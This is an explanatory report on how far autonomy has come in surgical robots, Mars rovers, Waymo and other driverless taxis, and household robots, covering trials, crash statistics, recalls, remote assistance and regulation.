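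The team recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal, a little over two hours in total, on four live rabbits. They trained a policy on these demonstrations and tested it on four other rabbits, using two general-purpose robot arms and a tool that cuts with electric current. In each test, a surgeon placed the instruments and handed over control. In three of the four rabbits, the policy grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought in the cutting tool and cut, all in 15 to 34 seconds and without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the control software stopped an arm at the handover because a joint was near its limit, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

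The robot operated on a living animal but was less autonomous than SRT-H. The surgeon pressed a key to move it from one phase to the next, because the output of the network meant to recognise the phases matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. Yee and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the change of endoscope.

### What a machine needs before it may decide

US approval is fairly easy for a robot that leaves the decisions to a surgeon. Lee and colleagues report that 44 of the 49 robots were cleared through a route called 510(k). This route requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which makers mostly do with tests that involve no patients. Only 19 of the 49 submissions included clinical data. Clinical data supported 13 of the 42 robots at level 1, but three of the four at level 2 and all three at level 3.

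Lee and colleagues describe a weakness in this route that they call predicate creep. Each new device only has to resemble an earlier one, so small changes can add up to a much more complex machine that regulators never assessed from the beginning. Lee and colleagues also report speculation that the FDA would put robots at levels 4 and 5 in its high-risk class. Devices in that class need premarket approval, which takes longer, costs more and requires stronger evidence.

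That evidence has to cover many kinds of patient. The gallbladders in the Johns Hopkins experiment came from healthy pigs, but surgeons usually remove human gallbladders because of gallstones or inflammation, and inflamed tissues are harder to tell apart. Developers also can't rely on how closely a policy imitates its recordings. When Yee and colleagues retrained more of their vision network, its predictions came closer to the surgeon's recorded movements, but in the simulator, dangerous pushing against the port or the tissue rose from 6% of attempts to 69%.

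Someone also has to be responsible for the result. Lee and colleagues explain that for current robots at levels 2 and 3, this is the surgeon, who reviews the proposed action before the robot carries it out. This works for bone milling, where the surgeon can inspect the whole cavity on a screen before the first cut. SRT-H plans about two seconds of movement at a time, so the surgeon has no complete plan to approve. If it cut the wrong duct, a court might have to decide whether the surgeon should have stopped it or the manufacturer had sold a defective product. Lee and colleagues note that regulators and medical societies have yet to settle the question of legal responsibility. They also report a concern that a robot that makes its own decisions might count as practising medicine, which is largely outside the FDA's authority.

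Finally, a person must be able to take over in time. The rabbit policy applied current for only three to five seconds per operation, which leaves little time to notice a mistake and react. The engineers therefore added automatic checks that let current flow only if the policy output a strong enough signal twice in a row while the jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator's safety switch was on. These checks prevent stray activation, but they cannot detect whether the jaws have closed on the right tissue.

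### Does caution cost lives?

Krieger argues that surgical robots should be more autonomous because an ageing population will need more operations than surgeons can comfortably perform. He expects each surgeon's caseload to double in ten years, and wants robots to take over parts of an operation, especially late in the day when a surgeon may be tired. If a robot were already more consistent than the average surgeon, each year of delay in using it would result in injuries that it could have prevented.

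Nobody has shown this for soft tissue. The worst complications are rare. Surgeons damage the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals, so even a thousand operations without such an injury would only just suggest that a robot was no worse. The tests on eight gallbladders and four rabbits were too small to reveal a problem that uncommon. A robot may also fail where a surgeon would not, as the change of endoscope showed.

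For now the case for caution is stronger, and regulation is probably not the main cause of delay. SRT-H has not yet removed a whole gallbladder from a living animal, and its developers lack the motion data to help them do so. The savings would also be modest at first, because Krieger wants a surgeon to supervise throughout, as a driver must with a Level 2 car. The robot could make the work less tiring, but it would not free the surgeon to treat another patient.

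Krieger expects autonomy to come in smaller steps. The FDA has already cleared a camera that follows the operation by itself, and he thinks robots could handle suction and hold tissue by themselves within a few years. These jobs help the surgeon see and reach the tissue, and mistakes in them are usually easier to reverse than a cut.

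## Mars rovers

The round-trip signal delay to Mars is about 10,000 times the delay in the gallbladder operation between New York and Strasbourg, so NASA cannot steer its rovers in real time. Instead, it sends a plan, usually once a day, and the rover carries it out alone. Perseverance, a car-sized rover that landed in February 2021 to collect rock samples, finds its own way for most of the distance it drives.

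### Why no one can drive by joystick

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which built the rover and runs it for NASA.) Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the average delay in one direction is

225,000,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes.

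Suppose an operator sees a rock in a picture from the rover and immediately sends an order to stop. The order arrives 25 minutes after the camera took the picture. Perseverance's top speed is only 4.2 centimetres a second, but at that speed it would have gone 63 metres by then.

The operator could instead move the rover one metre, wait for a new picture and then move it again. Each step would take at least 25 minutes, so the rover would cover about 10 metres in four and a half hours. Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in slightly less time on 19 June 2025, as JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) reports. Without constant contact with Earth, the step-by-step method would cover even less than 10 metres, and the rover generally has to stand still to communicate.

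### Planning a day's drive

Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, describe how the team worked in spring 2022, when the rover drove 5 kilometres to an ancient river delta in 31 sols. (A sol is a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth.)

An analyst first checks the data from the last drive. If a fault stopped the rover, or a wheel is off the ground, the analyst can rule out driving until the team has dealt with the problem. Engineers called rover planners then draw the next route on a three-dimensional model of the terrain, and software turns the drawing into commands. The planners usually plot the first 30 metres or so themselves, using the rover's latest pictures. Beyond that, they set waypoints up to about 120 metres apart and leave the rover to find its way between them.

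The planners also mark keep-out zones, such as those around craters and possible sand traps. The rover's navigation software measures only the shape of the ground, so it cannot detect that a smooth slope is loose sand. After simulating the drive, the team sends the commands to Mars. Before a weekend, the team may send enough commands for three sols.

### How the rover chooses a path

Perseverance usually sets off in the late morning, once its motors are warm. About once a metre, it takes two pictures at the same moment with a pair of cameras on its mast. McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, explain how it turns them into a map. For each point in the left picture, a processor looks along the same row of the right picture for the best match. The sideways shift between the two, d, gives the distance to the point:

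distance = f × b / d,

where b is the gap between the cameras and f is their focal length, measured in pixels like d. Nearby rocks shift more than distant ones. The rover adds the new measurements to a map of the height of the ground, and works out how far it has really moved by tracking features from one pair of pictures to the next. This second technique, visual odometry, reveals when the wheels are slipping.

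The software then considers about 1,700 paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). It runs a much slower safety check on only the best few. For each wheel, this check draws a box around the ground where the wheel could end up and finds the highest and lowest points in it. It uses those heights to calculate the worst possible tilt and the smallest gap between the rover's belly and the ground. The boxes get bigger on slopes and further along the path, because slipping makes the rover's future position less certain.

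The rover does all this while driving. As it drives one step of about a metre, it plans the next, using a map from the start of the step before. McHenry and colleagues estimate that it would drive less than half as fast if it had to stop to do this.

If no path passes the check, the rover stops and leaves the decision to people. This happened on sol 385, the last day of a weekend plan, when the route ran between two craters that the planners had marked as keep-out zones. The rover had driven 470 metres since anyone had confirmed its position, and its own estimate of where it was had become so uncertain that it could not rule out entering one of the zones. The planners had expected this, and the next day the rover drove 245 metres.

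### How much of the driving it does

Perseverance was free to steer around obstacles for 75% of the distance it had driven by December 2025, according to the breakdown by driving mode in *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). For another 23%, it followed a path sent from Earth. The paper also says that the rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, a figure that news reports often repeat, but this probably includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground without choosing the path. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023), for instance, says that the navigation system "evaluated" 88% of the first 17.7 kilometres. The 75% figure is therefore better for comparing how much robots decide.

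Even then, the rover rarely strays far from the route its planners chose. During the 2022 campaign it drove 5,065 metres to make 4,823 metres of progress along the planned route, so detours added about 5% to the distance.

Earlier rovers could also avoid obstacles, but seldom used that ability. The table's best 31-sol distances are those Rankin and colleagues had compiled by 2022. Its totals run to October 2026 and come from Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance*.

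| Rover | Landed | Farthest in 31 sols | Total distance | Share the rover navigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 2004 | 1.9 km | 45.16 km | About 5% |
| Curiosity | 2012 | 1.6 km | 38.15 km | Under 7% |
| Perseverance | 2021 | 5.1 km | 45.22 km | 75% |

Curiosity has almost the same body as Perseverance and the same top speed, but it has to stop while its computer processes images. It averages 11.3 metres an hour with visual odometry and obstacle avoidance on, compared with about 103 when both are off, so its planners usually preferred to choose the path themselves. Perseverance has a second computer for image processing and averages about 93 metres an hour when it navigates for itself, slightly more than when it follows a path from Earth. Curiosity has also covered less distance because of damaged wheels and the demands of sampling.

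Sojourner, NASA's first Mars rover, could detect some hazards in 1997. Self-navigation took about 25 years to go from this first demonstration to the normal way of driving.

### When people have to step in

Perseverance made 24 drives during the 2022 campaign. One ended early because the rover found no safe path and another because of a software bug, while the rest used all the time available. Two interruptions in 5 kilometres is a low intervention rate, but the planners had picked easy ground by choosing a 4.8-kilometre route around a field of sand ripples and rocky outcrops instead of a direct 2.4-kilometre route through it.

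Perseverance needed more human help on harder ground. For two months in 2024, it could not navigate for itself because the rocks were more densely packed and some slopes exceeded the 16-degree limit in its software. Engineers later raised the limit. On the climb out of Jezero Crater, the wheels slipped so much on loose ground that many drives stopped, so planners tried driving across the slope and in reverse.

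Smooth ground can be a problem too. Near the top of the climb, a 75-metre stretch was so featureless that visual odometry had nothing to track. Maimone and colleagues report that this stretch caused 34 failures, 42% of the mission's total up to December 2025. The planners knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself even after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it, so they told it to keep going as long as visual odometry worked once every 20 metres.

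### Ingenuity's flights

The same problem ended the flights of Ingenuity, a 1.8-kilogram helicopter that travelled to Mars attached to the underside of the Perseverance rover. Its engineers hoped for up to five test flights, but it made 72 between April 2021 and January 2024, covering about 17 kilometres. NASA used it to scout ahead and help choose the rover's route.

People on Earth set each flight's waypoints, height and speed. The helicopter did everything else, because it had to correct its balance many times a second. It estimated its position by tracking stones and other features in pictures from a downward-facing camera.

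Ingenuity's last flight, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop over sand ripples with few features to track. Perseverance could stop when its visual odometry failed, but a helicopter in the air still had to land. Investigators concluded that the navigation software had probably miscalculated Ingenuity's motion, so that it landed while still moving sideways and hit the slope of a ripple hard. The impact snapped its rotor blades, but it stayed in contact with the rover until November 2024.

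Since February 2026, Perseverance has found its own position using a processor in the onboard base station that relayed the Ingenuity helicopter's messages. This commercial processor is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main ones, which engineers chose because they withstand radiation. The rover turns pictures of its surroundings into an overhead view and matches that to a map made from orbit. The processor's memory has started to fail, so the rover repeats the calculation until two answers agree to within about 10 centimetres. The rover can now resolve the kind of uncertainty about its position that stopped it on sol 385, when only people on Earth could correct the error.

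### Choosing rocks

Rovers also choose some of the rocks they study. A program called AEGIS, first used on Opportunity and later on Curiosity and Perseverance, looks for rocks in the pictures taken after a drive. Scientists specify in advance what interests them, such as large or pale rocks. The program ranks what it finds and, on the two newer rovers, aims a laser instrument at the best match to measure its composition. Scientists can then receive measurements from a new place along with the first pictures of it.

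People still decide which rocks to drill, partly because the rover has few sample tubes. When eight were left in spring 2025, the team developed a way to empty a filled tube and reuse it if a better rock turned up.

### A route from a language model

In December 2025 JPL tested whether AI could also do some of the work of planners on Earth. Its engineers gave Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, pictures from orbit, slope data, and information from years of driving the rover. The model identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a route with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

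The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables, and they also made small changes. They adjusted the route in one narrow corridor because ground-level pictures, which the model had not received, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. JPL's description of a route made "without the input of human route planners" is therefore slightly too strong. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

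The rover itself was no more autonomous than before, because the model ran on Earth and the usual software steered between the waypoints. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, says JPL's engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time. That would help a team that has had up to 60 engineers but lost 25 between September 2024 and December 2025, and could replace only 40% of them. But the estimate is based on two drives, which together make up about 1% of the distance Perseverance had covered by October 2026.

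Maimone credited the rover's ability to choose its own path when it broke Opportunity's distance record that month. He also mentioned newer software that makes it check its position during a drive and steer less. In Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, he named sunlight as the next obstacle, because glare in the cameras forces the rover to park by mid-afternoon if it is driving towards the Sun.

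### Why a city street is harder

People now set Perseverance's goals about once a day, and the rover decides the details metre by metre. Its 133-megahertz processors are far slower than a phone's, but they are sufficient largely because driving on Mars is undemanding.

A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres in one second, while Perseverance covers 4 centimetres. The rocks on Mars also stay where they are, so a map from two steps ago is still accurate. In a city, a map of where people are standing is out of date almost at once, so a driverless taxi has to predict where they will go.

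Perseverance can also stop whenever the safe course is unclear, which usually loses a day's driving at most. A mistake can do far more harm, because nobody can tow a rover out of the sand. Spirit, Opportunity's twin, got stuck in 2009 and never got out. NASA therefore makes Perseverance's checks cautious and accepts some unnecessary stops. A driverless taxi that stopped as readily would block traffic and might leave its passenger in danger, and it could not wait until the next morning for instructions.

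## Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis already work among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars at city speeds. Waymo, the largest American operator, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 US cities with nobody at the wheel, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do. However, they kept driving into roadworks on freeways, and California barred them from every freeway in the state in November 2026.

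A Waymo car is Level 4 on the SAE scale. The passenger chooses the destination, and the company decides on which streets and in what weather its cars may drive. The car decides nearly everything else, including its lane, its speed and when to give way, though it occasionally requests advice from a person.

### From the desert to paid service

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert by itself. The best one drove 7.4 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six completed a third contest, held in mock city streets with other traffic. Google started a driverless car project in 2009 and hired engineers from the leading teams.

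In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of Google's cars. The project became Waymo, which began charging passengers near Phoenix in 2018, although most of its cars still had an employee at the wheel. In October 2020 it began offering the general public rides with nobody at the wheel. Regular service came five years after the Austin ride and 13 years after the mock city, much later than many executives had forecast.

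Waymo grew slowly at first. In May 2024 it gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, a tenth of the present number, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It now has more than 4,000 cars, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so each car makes about 18 trips a day on average. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco but only dozens in a new market such as Denver. In California, the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to state data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

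Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the closest in size. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in a single week in autumn 2025. Zoox, an Amazon company, began offering free rides in Las Vegas that September, in a vehicle with no steering wheel. Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, and gave its first rides without an employee on board about seven months later. The "Full Self-Driving" system in privately owned Teslas is separate and only Level 2.

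### How the car drives

A Waymo car carries cameras, radar and lidar, a scanner that sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. The distance to an object is

distance = speed of light × time / 2,

so a pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has bounced off something 30 metres away. Radar measures how fast objects are approaching and works well in rain. Cameras supply colour, which the car needs to read traffic lights, signs and the flashing lights of an ambulance.

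Software combines these signals into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed. It also matches the surroundings to a stored three-dimensional map on which Waymo has marked the lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic lights. The match gives the car's position to within centimetres and lets the software focus on whatever has moved or changed. Tesla relies on cameras, without lidar or a map of this kind. Its cars cost less and need less preparation in a new city, but the software has to infer distances from images.

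The car then predicts what other road users will do. For each one, a neural network produces several possible paths and a probability for each. If a cyclist is riding towards a parked van, the network might give an 80% chance that the cyclist will swing out around the van, a 15% chance of braking, and a 5% chance of turning off. These chances partly depend on the car, since a cyclist who hears it close behind may wait.

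The planner scores the car's possible movements on collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, comfort and progress. Overtaking the cyclist before the van might save four seconds, but the car should hang back even if there were only a 5% chance of the cyclist swinging out, because a collision is much worse than a short delay. The car repeats this process several times a second, so it can drop a wrong prediction almost immediately.

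If a sensor or computer fails, or a driverless taxi meets conditions outside its operating domain, the car has to stop safely by itself. Waymo fits its cars with backup computing, steering and braking for this purpose. Choosing where to stop is harder than stopping, as an accident in San Francisco showed in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, but then pulled over to the kerb because its software had misclassified the collision, dragging her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up the taxi business a year later.

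### How often the cars crash

Waymo's Safety Impact page compares the company's cars with human drivers every quarter. The edition with data through June 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles (437 million kilometres) in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

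To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers used police records and traffic counts from the same areas. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They also assumed that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raised the human rate to account for them.

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% lower, and those that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% lower. These figures count every crash, whoever caused it. The reduction varied a good deal between types of injury crash:

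| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human crash rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be smaller, but still 74%.

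Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines* (2026). They read the written accounts of crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 incidents met or might have met that standard. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

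The IIHS study helps explain why rear-end crashes fell least in Waymo's own figures. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often, because a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

The results by city were less consistent. ConsumerAffairs reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but the IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries. Waymo also gives busy districts extra weight, which may have raised its human benchmark.

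In a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims over more than 25 million miles than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, according to Waymo. Against cars of all ages the reduction was 92%, so newer equipment explains very little of it. Some critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports, and the comparison with newer cars addresses this objection.

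Empty taxis must help Waymo's injury figures somewhat, because nobody inside them can get hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by the same percentage.

It is less clear how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver, because the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody records how far they drive. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that according to its model an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school.

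Waymo's safety record does not show how safe its rivals are. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and according to ConsumerAffairs, only Waymo volunteered its mileage figures. The IIHS researchers could not calculate a useful crash rate for any other company. They also say that reading every crash account will become impractical as fleets grow.

### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

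Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car could travel many miles without one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND Corporation researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American average at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, and therefore

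r ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n miles with no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For that bound to match the human average, the cars would need

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet, at about 4 million miles a week, takes 16 months.

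Waymo had almost reached 275 million miles by the end of June 2026 and, at its usual pace, would have passed that distance in July. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If that counts as one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the distance needed to 435 million miles. Excluding the crash because the Waymo was blameless would be unfair, since the human average includes deaths in crashes where some of the drivers were blameless. Yet that average counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, so counting the whole death against Waymo is also too harsh.

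The national average is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough.

Serious injuries are more common, and the evidence on them is already strong. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, where human drivers would have had about 58. Results for a single city can still mislead. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo's cars had no such crash in 5.4 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 (Waymo, 2026). But an average driver would also drive that far without one about 30% of the time, since e^(−1.2) is 0.30.

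Measuring the death rate itself would take far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving. InsideEVs reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and a fleet of that size would need eight or nine years to drive that far. By then Waymo will have replaced the software many times, and miles driven by an old version are only limited evidence of how safe a new one is.

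### School buses, floods and traffic cones

Crash rates also exclude dangerous driving that hurts nobody. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses, and in December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Such a recall is usually a software update sent to the cars remotely. Austin's school district continued to record violations after the update.

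In May 2026 Waymo suspended its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. That month it also had its first serious trouble on freeways, where it had begun carrying passengers in late 2025. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that on 18 May seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled all 3,871 of them. It said in its filing that the software might not recognise the roadworks, or might give too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

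Updated cars returned to freeways from late July. By November, three had entered another closed section, on Route 101 near Burlingame. A fourth tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that someone could clear debris. Officers had to block its way with their vehicles.

Roadworks are difficult for a car that relies on a stored map, because cones and temporary signs override the mapped lanes. The layout is different each time, and at 65 miles an hour the car covers 29 metres every second. The repeat in November is more worrying than the original failure, because Waymo had studied the problem, changed the software and judged the cars ready to return.

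Waymo responded by shrinking the operating domain, withdrawing from freeways in California and its other markets. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The cars can still reach most destinations on ordinary streets, but longer trips take more time.

Federal investigators at NHTSA also opened an inquiry into Tesla's two-seat Cybercab one day after the car went into service in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

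### The people on call

When a Waymo car cannot interpret a situation, it sends pictures and a question to a person in an operations centre, who might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around a parked lorry. Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort, and has told the US Senate that its staff can drive a stuck car this way at up to 10 miles an hour.

Waymo does not publish its intervention rate, but in February 2026 it told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of the agents worked in the Philippines.

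A simple calculation shows what such a ratio requires. Suppose each car needs three minutes of help every two hours. That is 3/120, or 2.5% of the time, so one helper working without a pause could look after at most

1 / 0.025 = 40 cars.

The practical number of cars per helper is lower because calls overlap. With 25 cars, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the other 24 already needs help when a car calls (1 − 0.975²⁴). Sharing calls among a team greatly reduces this problem. If 16 helpers serve 400 cars, still 25 cars each, all 16 are busy at once only about 5% of the time.

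Waymo had 43 cars per agent, above the limit of 40, so its cars must need less help than those in this example, unless many were parked at the time. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

The calculation assumes that cars run into trouble independently, but sometimes one event affects many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from a person first. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in faster than its staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road and blocked traffic. If a company hired enough staff for such a day, most of them would be idle for the rest of the year, so Waymo changed the software to make the cars more decisive during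 power cuts.

Helpers also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked an agent whether the bus's signals were on. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

Driverless taxis need workers on the ground as well as remote agents. In Nashville, the ride-hailing company Lyft charges, cleans and maintains Waymo's cars at an 80,000-square-foot depot, according to Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*. Other crews go out to move cars that have stopped and cannot continue.

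### Permits and new cities

The United States has no federal driving test for software. NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls, while the states decide who may drive on their roads. Some vehicle standards assume a human driver, so the maker of a car without a steering wheel may need a federal exemption, which normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

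California is one of the stricter states. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and regular deployment. A company that wants to charge for rides also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Freedom Bunker reports that rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a company's operations and let police cite the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

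On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, saying that they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", but it let the service on city streets continue. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles. It may keep testing there with specialists at the wheel. Cruise lost its driverless permits altogether in 2023. The newer approach of restricting only part of a service gives a company more room to correct a fault and the regulator less reason to hesitate before acting.

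Other countries have written national rules. Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021 if a person supervises them remotely. In China, transport ministry guidelines from 2023 require at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. An operator bound by that ratio would need about 14 times as many people as Waymo had on duty for the same number of cars, however good its software was.

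Waymo's driving seems to transfer well to new cities. Its injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, although these cities differ in layout and traffic. Most of the delay in launching comes from work that must be repeated in each city. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company planned to begin there by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers. Waymo hopes to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

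Local agreement also takes time. Officials in San Diego objected to Waymo's arrival and asked the state for more say over where the taxis may go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Drivers there complain that Waymo's cars occupy public chargers. Waymo still cannot serve Los Angeles's main airport. Infobae reports that some of the largest American cities remain reluctant over fears of disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs. Lyft's finance chief, Michael Brous, told Sriram that driverless taxis would need "a long time" to become a large business, citing hardware, regulation, operations and a wider backlash against AI.

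Weather is another limit. Snow hides lane markings and kerbs and lengthens braking distances, and the five areas in Waymo's safety comparison get hardly any of it. Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, copes better with extreme weather, and the company opened in Denver in September 2026, a few weeks before the first snow usually falls there.

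## Household robots

The robots common in homes today vacuum floors and mow lawns. Each does one job, and a stray cable can still stop it. Robots that fold laundry, make beds and clear up kitchens are mostly still being tested. In a 2026 test in 30 unfamiliar homes, a humanoid robot completed 56% of the chores it attempted.

Unlike a driverless taxi, a household robot has to touch nearly everything it works with. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Homes also differ from one another and change from day to day. Amazon can design a warehouse around its robots, but few people would rebuild a kitchen for a robot or retrain the robot whenever they bought a new duvet. A useful household robot therefore needs transfer, the ability to succeed with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training.

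In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded six household jobs on a five-step scale that runs from "early research stage" to "production deployment". They rated no job above the middle step, "validated in lab".

| Job | Grade | What robots had not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use on the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Reliable success at the first try |
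| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Dishwasher, storage and wiping, all by one robot |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Pouring without spills, and coping with new plants and pots |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Lifting the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | A whole recipe, or learning a new one |

Folding towels is the household task on which robots have progressed furthest. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded towels it had not handled before, taking about 25 minutes per towel. By early 2026 robots from the company DYNA Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels met the required quality. Regular service came about 15 years after the first demonstration, and it is in laundries, where the towels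 are much alike.

### How a robot learns a chore

Many of the newest household robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A well-documented example is π0.5 (pronounced "pi oh five"), from the American company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues explain in the paper *π0.5* how they built it.

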